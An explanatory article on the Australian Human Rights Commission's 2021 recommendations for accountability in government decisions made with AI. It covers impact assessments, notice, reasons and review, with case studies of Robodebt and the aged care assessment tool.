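# The Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations on accountability for government decisions made with AI

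## What the Commission recommended in 2021

Australian law lets federal agencies use computer programs to make certain decisions about people's tax, visas and social security. In May 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission published *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), written by Commission staff and Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner. The report covers topics from facial recognition to television captions. Its fifth chapter, on the government's own use of artificial intelligence (AI) to decide individual cases, makes seven recommendations to the Australian Government, numbered 2 to 8. They aim to keep such decisions lawful and to ensure that the people affected can learn how an agency reached a decision and contest it.

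### The Commission and its three-year project

The Commission is an independent statutory body responsible for promoting and protecting human rights. The Australian Government described the Commission in its latest national report to the UN Human Rights Council (2026) as an "A-status" national human rights institution, the top grade for independence under an international accreditation scheme. Section 11 of the *Australian Human Rights Commission Act 1986* gives the Commission power to examine laws for conflict with human rights, inquire into acts that may breach those rights, and report to the minister on laws that Parliament should make.

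The Commission's recommendations do not bind the government or Parliament, and no court can enforce them. The Commission's fact sheet *Technology* (April 2026) still lists carrying out the 2021 recommendations as a priority for the government. It also records the Commission's continuing concern that AI in government decision making lacks appropriate legislative safeguards.

The Human Rights and Technology project began with a conference in Sydney that drew more than 400 people, according to the Australian Local Government Association (ALGA). The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Issues Paper* (2018) started the consultation that July. After roundtables, expert interviews and written submissions, the Commission's *Discussion Paper* (2019) put firm proposals out for comment in December 2019. Its goals were for users of AI to comply with human rights law, minimise harm and remain accountable.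 Santow complained in the Commission's *Commission calls for ethical AI* (2019) that organisations were "beta testing" new technology on vulnerable people.

The comments changed the Commission's final recommendations. The Discussion Paper had raised the idea that courts should presume a decision made with AI was unlawful if the person responsible could not reasonably explain it. As Farthing and colleagues recount, several civil liberties groups liked this idea. Amazon Web Services thought it would hold back innovation, and the Allens Hub, a research centre at the University of New South Wales, objected that it would single out one technology. The Commission left the presumption out of its seven recommendations but kept a rule against government decisions that nobody can explain. It had also asked how agencies should work out whether AI was worth using. Some respondents suggested a cost-benefit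 analysis, but most preferred an assessment focused on human rights, and the Commission agreed.

Santow's covering letter to the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, is dated 1 March 2021. The Commission released the Final Report in May, with 38 recommendations. The Commission's *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021) described the report as the result of three years of consultation.

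### Administrative decisions and how people challenge them

Chapter 5 is about administrative decisions, which are made for the government under legal authority and affect a particular person's rights or interests. Farthing and colleagues give the example of a taxpayer who cannot pay a tax debt on time and asks for an extension, which the Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, or an official with delegated power, grants or refuses. The decision-maker needs a source of power, normally an Act of Parliament, and has to follow any procedure the law sets, which might include hearing from the taxpayer first. A minister's choice to introduce a bill is also a government decision, but it generally falls outside this body of law.

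Someone who disagrees with an administrative decision may have up to three ways to challenge it.

- **Internal review** takes place inside the agency. A different official, usually at least as senior as the first, looks at the matter again.
- **Merits review** goes to an outside body, usually a tribunal. The tribunal takes the place of the original decision maker, with all the same powers, and can make a new decision. It exists only where legislation expressly provides for it.
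- **Judicial review** goes to a court, which asks only whether the decision was lawful. If it was not, the court will generally send the matter back for a fresh decision. Section 75(v) of the Constitution guarantees this kind of review for decisions of Commonwealth officers.

If the tax official follows every rule but still makes a harsh decision on weak evidence, a tribunal with power over that type of decision could grant the extension itself. A court might have to let the refusal stand, because a poor decision can still be lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, can recommend a change but generally cannot order one.

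Administrative law matters more in Australia than in many similar countries because Australia has no federal human rights act or constitutional bill of rights. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have their own human rights statutes. At federal level, Australia has joined seven core human rights treaties, but a person who thinks a federal agency has breached one of them will usually need some other legal ground to win in court. Little has changed. A late 2025 opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Australia’s human rights report has been quietly buried*, criticised the government for still not having responded to a parliamentary inquiry on human rights law after eighteen months.

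### What counts as an AI-informed decision

The Commission's central term is "AI-informed decision making". As Farthing and colleagues define it in Chapter 4, AI must have "materially assisted" a decision, or the process of reaching one, and there must be a "legal, or similarly significant, effect" on a person.

The definition covers the process as well as the result, so a system can raise a human rights problem before anyone looks at its outputs, for instance if a tool for predicting reoffending gives weight to race. The word "materially" excludes trivial uses, such as typing up a decision in a word processor built with AI. A decision that relies on a score from an AI system generally counts as AI-informed, even if a human being makes the final choice. The phrase about legal or similar effects comes from the European Union's data protection law. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information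 Commissioner's Office, cites access to a social security benefit as an example of a legal effect and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one.

Much then depends on what "AI" means, and the Commission conceded that the term is vague. It used the term for a cluster of techniques, including machine learning, neural networks and "some forms of automation". It never said which forms of automation it excluded, but it described automation broadly, as any computational system that automatically applies "algorithms or other rules" to the facts of a case, whether the system issues the decision or only gives a recommendation to an official. A system doesn't have to learn from data to fit this description. The wording of Recommendation 6, "automation and other forms of artificial intelligence", confirms this reading.

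This definition is broad enough to cover Robodebt, the federal scheme that compared two sets of income records by fixed rules and sent welfare recipients automatic debt notices. The Commission used it as its first case study of AI in government. A narrower definition could easily have excluded it. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, had described AI as using a non-human system "to learn from experience and imitate human intelligent behaviour", and Robodebt's rules did not learn from experience. Safeguards that applied only to machine learning would not have covered the best-known failure of automated government in Australia.

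### A decision first, whatever made it

Farthing and colleagues state the principle behind Chapter 5: "An AI-informed decision is first and foremost a decision." An agency that must give someone a fair hearing or weigh certain factors must still do so when it uses software. The Commission therefore wanted the government to first apply existing law properly, and to add new rules only where that law falls short.

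The Commission gave three reasons to be wary of laws that regulate AI itself. First, the uses of AI are too varied for one set of general rules. Second, the term "AI" is too imprecise for legislation, which people must be able to follow and courts to apply. Third, people are affected by how an organisation uses a technology, so a law that prescribes one technical method may stifle innovation without protecting anyone. The Commission preferred laws about outcomes, such as a requirement that procedures be fair, which leaves the agency to decide how to meet it. It allowed exceptions for particularly dangerous uses, above all facial recognition.

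In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, a majority of the Full Federal Court held that a decision requires a mental process as well as an outward expression of the conclusion. A letter that a tax official had generated with a computer program was therefore not a reviewable decision. If that reasoning extends to fully automated systems, courts may have less to review as agencies automate more. Recommendation 6 would address part of this problem through legislation stating that, for the purpose of giving reasons, "decision" includes automated decisions.

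The Commission's position also seems somewhat inconsistent. It declined to propose a statutory definition of AI-informed decision making because it thought it would be problematic to create legal rights that depend on whether a decision involved AI. Yet two of its recommendations would create such rights. Under Recommendation 3, a person would receive notice only if AI had played a material part in the decision, and under Recommendation 8, the same fact could allow them to appeal to a tribunal. Two people whom an agency turned down under the same Act might then have different rights of appeal, depending on whether AI had helped make the decision. That may be defensible, given that one faulty system can repeat the same error across thousands of cases. But whoever drafted the legislation would still have to define AI-informed decision making.

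For agencies planning a new system, the Commission offered five questions, and it wanted a yes to each.

1. Does the system produce lawful decisions?
2. Is the decision making transparent, so that people know when and how an organisation is using AI?
3. Can someone give reasons or an explanation for the decisions?
4. Is it clear who is legally responsible for a decision?
5. Is there appropriate human oversight and review?

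According to the Commission, these questions place no extra requirements on AI-informed decisions. Chapter 5 is structured around four of them. It makes no separate recommendation on the question of legal responsibility, because the Commission considered responsibility usually clear. In its chapter on private companies, the Commission proposed a legal presumption that whoever is responsible for using the AI is liable for the decision.

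### The seven recommendations

| Group | No. | What the Australian Government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | 2 | Legislate to require a human rights impact assessment before any agency uses an AI-informed system for administrative decisions |
| Transparent | 3 | Legislate to require notice to affected people when AI has played a material part, with information on how to challenge the decision |
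| Transparent | 4 | Commission an audit of all current and proposed AI-informed decision making by or for federal agencies |
| Explainable | 5 | Make no administrative decision for which the decision maker cannot generate reasons or a technical explanation |
| Explainable | 6 | Amend the law so that existing rights to reasons apply however an agency decides, and include a technical explanation on request |
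| Explainable | 7 | Engage an expert body to write guidance on producing reasons and technical explanations |
| Reviewable | 8 | Legislate for merits review of any AI-informed administrative decision, generally by an independent tribunal |

Recommendations 2, 3, 6 and 8 need Parliament to pass legislation. The government could order the audit and the guidance without legislation. It could also adopt the rule against unexplainable decisions as policy, but a later government could drop that policy just as easily.

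Under Chapter 5, an agency could have kept using an existing system that produced proper reasons, and the chapter contains no general pause. Press coverage made the package sound more drastic. In *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner*, Sadler reported on the news site InnovationAus that the Commission wanted a pause on automation and algorithms in government decision making until protections were in place. Santow did call for a moratorium on opaque AI, meaning systems whose results nobody can explain.

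Recommendation 22 called for a new AI Safety Commissioner. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an independent statutory office that would guide agencies and companies, build up the expertise of existing regulators and advise Parliament. The office, or another expert body, would carry out the audit and write the guidance on reasons, and could also help agencies with their impact assessments. The summary does not list any power to penalise an agency or shut down a system. By April 2026 the Australian Human Rights Commission thought that the government's new AI Safety Institute might partly fill the role.

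The Commission also had evidence that the public wanted such safeguards. Between 23 and 26 July 2020, the polling firm Essential surveyed 1,058 Australian adults for the Commission about automated government decisions. Farthing and colleagues report that 85% thought it important to know that a decision was automated, 88% to be given reasons for it, and 87% to be able to appeal. Most of these people chose "very important" over the milder option: 59% for notice, 67% for reasons and 68% for appeal.

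Questions like these are easy to agree with because they don't mention the cost of the safeguard. In a larger survey from the same year by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the federal privacy regulator, 82% of 2,866 respondents wanted a right to have a human review any decision made using AI, "even if this costs the organisation money". That cost would fall on the organisation, not directly on respondents, and neither survey asked whether people would accept higher taxes or a longer wait for their benefits in return.

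## Before a system is used: the human rights impact assessment

Recommendation 2 would make a human rights impact assessment (HRIA) compulsory before an agency starts using a system. An HRIA is a structured check of whether the planned system is lawful and how it would affect people's rights. Farthing and colleagues extended this duty to decisions made on the government's behalf, because state-owned businesses and non-government bodies increasingly make such decisions.

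### Consultation and the four tests

The agency would consult the public, especially the people the system is most likely to affect. Several respondents to the Commission's Discussion Paper cited Robodebt as a reason to hear from both vulnerable people and the staff who run such systems. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner had recommended consultation at least during procurement and during the HRIA. If an agency first consults people after signing the contract, acting on their answers will be expensive.

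The agency would then assess whether the system complies with Australia's human rights obligations, whether it automates any discretion, whether human decision makers can properly review its decisions, and whether legislation authorises and governs it. The Commission set no pass marks. For a system that decides benefits, the evidence might look like this:

| Test | Evidence for going ahead | Reason to stop |
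|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Trials of the finished system on realistic cases, with separate results for groups such as people with disability | One group suffers more errors, and the agency can neither fix nor justify this |
| Discretion | A list of every step that the law leaves to judgement, and of who takes it | A fixed rule settles something that the law tells an official to weigh |
| Human review | An official with the power, time and information to replace a wrong result | The official can only correct the data and run the program again |
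| Legislation | A law that permits this kind of automated decision and sets safeguards | The agency relies on its general power to run the scheme |

Error rates alone would not show whether a system passes the first test, because even a perfectly accurate tool could be unfair if officials used it only in poor suburbs. In February 2020 a Dutch court found that SyRI, an automated tool for detecting welfare fraud, breached the right to private and family life. The UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty had told the court that the authorities used SyRI mostly in areas with many poor and vulnerable residents, and that the government refused to disclose its risk model.

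Farthing and colleagues wrote that the government should proceed with a system only if it has "sufficient confidence" that the system would not breach human rights. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, so a lack of evidence is a reason to wait. They also referred agencies to a 2019 guide by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who advised against automating any step if doing so would break administrative or privacy law, make decisions less accurate or significantly undermine public confidence in government.

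The recommendation is weaker than this. It would require an agency to carry out an HRIA, but it does not expressly require the agency to pass the assessment or publish it, and no outside body has to approve the result. An agency could record a serious problem and go ahead anyway. Whoever drafted the legislation would have to prevent that.

### Why discretion is the hard case

Some legal conditions are easy to program, such as a minimum age for a pension. Others call for judgement, such as whether a person has made reasonable efforts to find work. An agency could turn that into a rule of ten job applications a month, but the program would then fail someone who had spent the month in hospital. An official who applied the rule that rigidly would be acting unlawfully, which lawyers call fettering a discretion, because the law requires them to consider the individual case.

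Justice Melissa Perry, a Federal Court judge, wrote in 2017 that discretion can involve "complex and subtle questions" that an automated system may be unable to answer. She also worried that demand for efficiency may lead lawmakers to replace discretions with rules "too readily" so that computers can make the decisions. This would defeat the second test, because once Parliament has turned a discretion into a rule, a system that applies the rule automates no discretion, and the agency can truthfully report that there is no problem.

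Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, observed in the same year that such systems can exercise "a kind of discretionary function", for example when a machine learning system predicts or determines an outcome. This contradicts Perry less than it seems to, because French was describing what software can do, and an Act may still require a person to make the choice. But French's point means that an agency cannot pass the second test just by showing that nobody programmed a fixed rule, since a model trained on past decisions may have learned one.

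The Commission did not propose a ban on automating discretion. An agency could let software check dates and residence, and leave the judgement to an official. This works only if the official is free to depart from the software's result.

### Cost, delay and Canada's alternative

Two respondents, Kablamo and WiseLaw, considered public consultation impractical or unnecessary because of the cost and time, although Farthing and colleagues also list WiseLaw among the supporters of consultation. The Commission replied that an agency could often carry out the HRIA while preparing a statement of compatibility, which must already accompany a bill to Parliament and explains the bill's effect on human rights. Since the fourth test requires legislation, this would avoid some duplication.

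It is only a partial answer. A department can write a statement of compatibility without consulting anyone, so the cost of consultation remains. The bill may also be introduced long before the software is finished. If the agency later changes the system, the assessment Parliament received will not describe the system in use.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* deals with cost differently, by matching safeguards to risk. In the 2019 version that the Commission examined, an agency had to complete a public algorithmic impact assessment, which rated the likely effect on individuals, including on their human rights, as low, moderate, high or very high. At the top two levels, a human had to intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. The Commission also wanted a "risk-based approach", but it did not set levels or say which safeguards each would require.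 Canada's method is probably cheaper for low-risk systems and harder to evade for high-risk ones, if agencies rate their own systems honestly.

### What drafters now require

The most progress has been on the fourth test. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the government's bills, publishes notes for the departments that instruct it. Its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), last updated on 5 March, states that a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The Ombudsman's 2019 guide did not go as far, advising that the authority for such decisions would be "beyond doubt" only if legislation specifically enabled them.

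A department must consult the Attorney-General's Department before it asks for such a provision, and should seek its advice if the system may exercise discretion or judgement. The provision must define which decisions the system may make, and name the holder of a position, such as the minister or head of the department, as ultimately responsible. The law will usually treat the computer's decision as that person's. This should help if courts extend the reasoning in *Pintarich* to fully automated systems. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel also warns departments that Senate committees will check whether a system could fetter a discretion by applying preset criteria inflexibly.

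This falls well short of an HRIA. The note is not official policy, and it includes no public consultation or published assessment. It helps only when a department is preparing new legislation. The requirement for express authority covers only systems that make the decision themselves. The note counts a system that recommends a decision as automated decision-making, but the department may not need express authority for it, even if officials accept nearly every recommendation. The Commission's fourth test would cover both kinds of system.

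### The four tests applied to aged care

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) has classified older people's need for home care since November 2025. An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters details of their health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority for Support at Home, the federal home care program.

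The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists that the IAT is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not AI, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025). The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also describes a rules-based algorithm. The Commission's definition is broad enough to cover the tool either way. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (22 April 2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners called the Commission's principles for AI-informed decisions "directly relevant" to such tools. They listed clear legal authority, effective human oversight, transparency and review.

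The department's May 2025 guide still allowed assessors to adjust the IAT's results, but the department removed that power before the launch. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway, but not full human override* that nobody had consulted care providers or consumer advocates about the removal, a fact that emerged at a Senate estimates hearing. Any earlier feedback to the department was therefore about a tool that a human could overrule.

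Someone claimed at the same hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department has since cited 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to revise the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). So "never trialled" is too strong if it refers to the questions, but the department has not pointed to a live trial of the final system under the final rules.

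Such a trial might have exposed a problem with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress quickly. Liao reports that the IAT repeatedly underrated the urgency of these cases. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for them. A trial could also have tested the criticism, made in an analysis published by Aged Care Insite, that errors compound across the 11 validated tools the IAT combines. Errors in separate scales can also cancel out, and it is hard to know which happened without results from the finished algorithm. None of this proves that the IAT breaches anyone's human rights, but the Commission's standard was sufficient confidence that it would not, and the department has not published evidence to justify that confidence.

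The IAT may formally pass the test on discretion, because assessors have no discretion over the classification for the algorithm to automate. Perry feared this outcome. Whether a frail person needs more help at home seems a natural question for professional judgement, but the rules now settle it by formula.

The IAT as launched fails the human review test because the assessor could not change a classification that seemed clinically wrong. The government later let the assessment delegate, the official who finalises the assessment, send it back to the assessor to correct errors, but the algorithm still produced the classification. This change helps when the assessor ticked the wrong box, but not when all the answers are correct and the formula doesn't capture the person's needs.

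Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* rejects the comparison with Robodebt partly because an assessor still interviews each older person, whereas Robodebt's notices went out automatically. The interview should reduce errors in the data, but it does not give the assessor any power over the result.

The IAT does best on the fourth test, legislation, because its classification process is in the Aged Care Rules, whereas Robodebt lacked legal authority. But the Commission also wanted legislation to contain the safeguards needed to protect human rights, and here the law prevents assessors from correcting a bad result. The same legislation that satisfies the fourth test can therefore make an agency fail the third.

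### What the complaints can show

By early June 2026 people had made 989 requests for review of IAT decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of them. Liao reports that the department affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. Applicants withdrew another 215. The outcomes of the remaining 65 finalised requests are unexplained.

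Reviewers affirmed or changed 224 decisions, and changed 59% of them. That is a high rate, but people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and 224 is a small number beside the 200,000 assessments of the previous year. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents providers, collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers chose these cases and earn more when funding rises. These figures are good evidence that the IAT makes mistakes that matter, but not of how often it makes them.

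A Senate committee began an inquiry into Support at Home in November 2025. The Inspector-General of Aged Care announced 19 recommendations for reform in *Our submission to the Support at Home Senate inquiry*. The full *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits and rising prices among the settings that are "all too often accelerating decline" in older people.

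### The override bill and the case for uniformity

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against it. The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result they believed understated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the department had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a backdated reassessment. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives to become law.

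The government argues that aged care funding is limited and that uniform classification distributes it consistently and equitably. This argument has some merit. If every assessor can adjust results, two people with the same needs may receive different funding because one assessor was more generous, which leaves less money for others. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae also claimed that the bill would cost $6 to $11 billion and add about five months to waiting times. Egan (2026) called these claims unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. Any extra delay would matter, though, since the ANAO counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

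Rae's cost estimate is hard to reconcile with the minister's other argument, that the tool fails to capture the needs of only a "small number of people". Correcting a few classifications should not cost billions. Both claims could be true if assessors would often raise funding that the IAT had set correctly, or if most of the cost came from reassessing past cases, but Rae would need to show this. Consistency is also a limited defence, because a formula that misses how fast an illness progresses will make the same mistake for everyone with that illness.

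In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries produced a result, and the Ombudsman said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct.

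The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Under the plan Rae outlined in July, the delegate could escalate a case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could then use their own discretion.

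That would let one person depart from the formula, but the assessor who had met the older person and the delegate still could not. Craig Gear, head of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, was quoted in Aged Care Insite welcoming escalation as "a step in the right direction", but he wanted the government to clarify how people could appeal and how advocates would take part. The government has also announced an independent review of how the IAT sets classifications and priorities. The report is due in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the tool was first used to decide cases.

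## What the affected person must be given: notice, reasons and independent review

Suppose an Act lets an agency make hardship payments to people who cannot reasonably meet their rent. Ms Tran, who works casual shifts in a kitchen, applies for one. A machine learning model estimates each applicant's chance of missing rent, and an official who has seen Ms Tran's low score refuses her application. She can't question the score until she knows that it exists.

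### Notice that an agency used AI

Under Recommendation 3, legislation would require the agency to tell Ms Tran that it had materially used AI in her case and how she could challenge the result. The second requirement addresses the concern of respondents who thought that notice alone would be of little use. Some also wanted the notice to describe how the agency had relied on AI, but the recommendation does not require this or specify when the agency must give notice. For private companies, the Commission wanted notice both before and after a decision where practical. Early notice would help Ms Tran too, because she could check the agency's data before anyone relied on it.

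Some respondents objected to the cost, because agencies would have to send more notices as they used more AI. The Law Council of Australia agreed that this could be onerous but still thought the notices worthwhile. The Digital Industry Group, which represents technology companies, warned of "notice fatigue" if people received only default information.

The cost of giving notice is a weak objection when an agency refuses an application, because the agency has to write to the person anyway. A better objection is that people may start to ignore notices if they get too many, since Recommendation 3 covers everyone affected, including people whose applications succeed and who have nothing to challenge. Parliament could exempt routine favourable decisions, and Farthing and colleagues acknowledge that notice laws sometimes contain such exceptions.

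Parliament has instead chosen a more general duty. From 10 December 2026, the *Privacy Act 1988* will require agencies and many businesses to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. According to the law firm Maddocks, an agency's policy must include the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds they help to make.

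This duty covers more technology than Recommendation 3. According to Thomsons' *Opening the black box*, a "computer program" can be anything from a spreadsheet formula to a fully automated AI model, and the duty can apply whether the outcome is good or bad for the person. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* adds that the duty may apply even when a human makes the final decision. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that it also covers decisions made after the start date using information collected earlier.

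The limits of the duty are less clear. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) consulted on them in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), published in May. The Law Council of Australia replied in *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* that the wording left "considerable latitude" and that the OAIC's guidance would be crucial. The OAIC released its guidance on 30 September. The summary of its *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) refers to programs that "make or inform" significant decisions. "Inform" sounds broader than the statutory phrase "substantially and directly related", but the statute prevails because the guidance does not bind agencies.

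Ms Tran's agency could comply with one sentence on its website: "We use computer programs to help decide applications for rent payments, using income, banking and housing information." She would have to find this sentence herself, and she could not learn from it whether the agency had used a program in her case or how to challenge the refusal.

Agencies have a poor record of publishing such information voluntarily. The OAIC reviewed 23 agencies' websites for *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. Only four (17%) disclosed automated decision-making in the information that freedom of information law requires them to publish. Outside sources suggested that another two were probably using it. The OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 used it, so some of them may have had nothing to disclose. The audit in Recommendation 4 would have shown whether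 they did use it.

Britain gives people individual rights, but for a narrower set of decisions. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that since February 2026 people there have had a right to information about significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. They can also make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. They would probably not cover Ms Tran if the official had properly considered her case, whereas Recommendation 3 would cover her either way.

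### The right to reasons

Ms Tran will next want to know why the agency refused her, but judge-made common law does not entitle her to an explanation. In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), the High Court held that administrative decision makers have no general common law duty to give reasons.

A person's right to written reasons must come from legislation. The *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* (ADJR Act) provides one for many decisions made under federal Acts, and the legislation for the federal merits review tribunal provides another for most decisions that the tribunal can review. Where the right exists, section 25D of the *Acts Interpretation Act 1901* requires the decision maker to at least state their findings on the facts that mattered and identify the material they relied on.

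Recommendation 6 would amend section 25D to make clear that a "decision" includes one made using automation or AI. Anyone entitled to reasons could also request a technical explanation, in a form that someone with relevant expertise could assess and validate. The agency would have to provide this explanation within "a reasonable time", whereas the ADJR Act requires ordinary reasons within 28 days.

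The Commission's recommendation would not help people who have no existing right to reasons. Ms Tran would probably be one of them if she had applied to a grant program that was not set up under an Act. The Australian Lawyers Alliance and several other respondents wanted a right to an explanation for all AI-informed decisions. The Commission accepted that there might be a case for more transparency when AI is involved, but recommended only that AI should not weaken an existing right. A private member's bill introduced in September 2026 would go further by requiring agencies to explain significant automated decisions to the people affected, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

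### Two explanations of one refusal

Ms Tran's agency might produce these two documents, with invented figures:

| | Statement of reasons for Ms Tran | Technical explanation for an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Result | We refused your application because we found that you can pay your rent of $420 a week. | The model scored the application at 0.31. Officials normally refuse below 0.40. |
| Main finding | Your income averaged $1,150 a week from 1 March to 23 May 2026. | Starting from the average score of 0.46, bank deposits took off 0.19, length of tenancy took off 0.03 and rent added 0.07. |
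| Material used | Your bank statements, your lease and a computer estimate of your risk of missing rent. | Model version 4.2, trained on 61,000 past applications. It counts every bank deposit as income. |
| Checking the result | You can send us corrections, ask for an internal review or apply to the tribunal. | With deposits of $750 a week and nothing else changed, the score is 0.52. In tests, the model scored 8% of eligible applicants below 0.40, and 13% of those in casual work. |

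Ms Tran can find the mistake from the statement of reasons. She earned $9,000 over those 12 weeks, or $750 a week, but a $4,800 loan from her sister was counted as income, which raised the average to $1,150. She can't tell whether the mistake changed the result. An expert can see from the technical explanation that it probably did, because the corrected score is above the usual cut-off. The expert can also see that the model fails casual workers more often than others, which Ms Tran could not have learned from her own case.

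The Commission thought that ordinary reasons would be enough for most people. It wanted the technical explanation for cases where someone needs to verify that the stated reasons were the real ones. Drawing on a European Parliament study, Farthing and colleagues describe three approaches:

- **Model explanation** uses a simpler model, which people can fully interpret, to capture the logic of the opaque one.
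- **Model inspection** examines particular properties of the opaque model, such as its error rate for casual workers.
- **Outcome explanation** accounts for one result, such as Ms Tran's 0.31.

A plausible explanation can still be false. Suppose the agency's model is opaque, and the agency explains it with a simpler model that gave the same answer in 95% of past cases. The simpler model might reject Ms Tran because of her deposits, while the original rejects her because of her suburb, where most applicants have high deposits. The error would be hard to notice because both models reject her, but Ms Tran could prove that the $4,800 was a loan and be refused again because of her suburb. To find the error, an expert would have to change only the deposits and rerun the original model, so a technical explanation is of limited value if nobody can test it against the original.

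Officials' own reasons can mislead in the same way. An official who simply followed the score might write that the rent seemed affordable on the evidence. That statement would look adequate under section 25D but leave out the real reason for the refusal, which was the score.

### The rule against unexplainable decisions

Recommendation 5 deals with systems that cannot be explained. The government should not make an administrative decision if the decision maker "cannot generate reasons or a technical explanation" for the person affected. This applies to every administrative decision, whether or not that person has a legal right to reasons, so it covers some people whom Recommendation 6 does not. But it only requires the agency to be able to explain the decision, and does not entitle the person to receive the explanation.

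The word "or" weakens the rule because, read literally, it lets an agency use a system that produces a technical file but no reasons Ms Tran could understand, or one that gives her readable reasons for a score no expert can trace. Elsewhere in the chapter, the Commission wrote that the government "should not be permitted" to use opaque AI if this leaves the authority unable to generate reasons. That wording would exclude the first system but not the second. Requiring both kinds of explanation would exclude both systems.

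"Should not be permitted" also suggests a legal ban, but unlike Recommendation 3, this recommendation does not call for legislation. If the government adopted it only as policy, a breach would not by itself give Ms Tran grounds to go to court.

Generative AI has since made the rule easier to satisfy. In 2021, an agency that could not produce reasons for a result was probably using a black box. A language model can now write fluent reasons for almost any result, including one it had no part in reaching. The rule therefore excludes very few systems unless "reasons" means the actual reasons for the decision.

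Legal scholars have begun to examine such uses. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) considers generative AI in administration, in response to Yee-Fui Ng's book *Combatting the Code*, which examines many cases of predictive AI. Boughey's *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits AI with apparent benefits, such as faster medical diagnosis and more accessible meetings, but describes widespread concern about "cognitive surrender" among students, who may fail to develop research, writing and critical thinking skills when they use a language model to do their assignments. An official who uses a model to draft reasons could surrender similarly. The Commission claimed that giving reasons promotes real consideration of the issues, but this benefit is lost if the official only skims a finished draft.

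### The objections to explanation

The Discussion Paper proposed banning AI-informed decision making that could not produce "reasonable explanations". Amazon Web Services, Telstra and the Australian Academy of Science thought this requirement could inhibit innovation. Amazon and Microsoft also wanted to know what "reasonable" meant, since it would vary with the context. Recommendation 5 does not use the word "reasonable".

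The Commission conceded that it may be impossible to generate reasons for some forms of AI, but said that technical difficulty does not excuse a government from basic accountability and that nobody should assume the benefits of opaque systems outweigh the risks. This argument applies more strongly to government than to business, because Ms Tran has only one agency to apply to, whereas a customer turned down by one bank can try another.

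The rule could still cause more eligible people to lose payments. If an opaque model wrongly refused 5% of eligible people and an explainable one refused 8%, the agency would have to use the explainable one. But people wrongly refused by the opaque model would find it much harder to discover and prove the error.

There were separate objections to technical explanations. Amazon and the Allens Hub pointed out that technical information could include proprietary, confidential or personal material. Telstra and others doubted that such information would help an ordinary person understand or challenge a decision. The Castan Centre for Human Rights Law suggested plain disclosure statements that left out sensitive details. The AI Now Institute and the Actuaries Institute suggested having an independent professional review the system, so that the agency would not have to disclose technical information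 widely.

Independent review is good at finding faults that affect many people, such as the higher error rate for casual workers, but it would probably miss the loan from Ms Tran's sister. The Commission kept the individual right to an explanation but limited it to people who request one, and it mentioned a proposal that the government supply neutral experts to help them. It did not say how an agency should handle a supplier's trade secrets. This is simplest to deal with before the agency signs the contract, when it can still choose another supplier.

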